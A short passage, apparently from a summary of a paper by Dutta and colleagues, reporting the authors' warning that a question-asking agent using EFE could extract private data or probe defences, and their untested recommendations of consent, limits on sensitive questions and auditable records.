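Dutta and colleagues warn that a system that asks better questions could also extract private information or probe another system's defences more efficiently, and they do not claim that EFE makes an agent safe. They recommend consent for collecting personal data, limits on sensitive questions and records that others can audit, but they did not test any of these measures.
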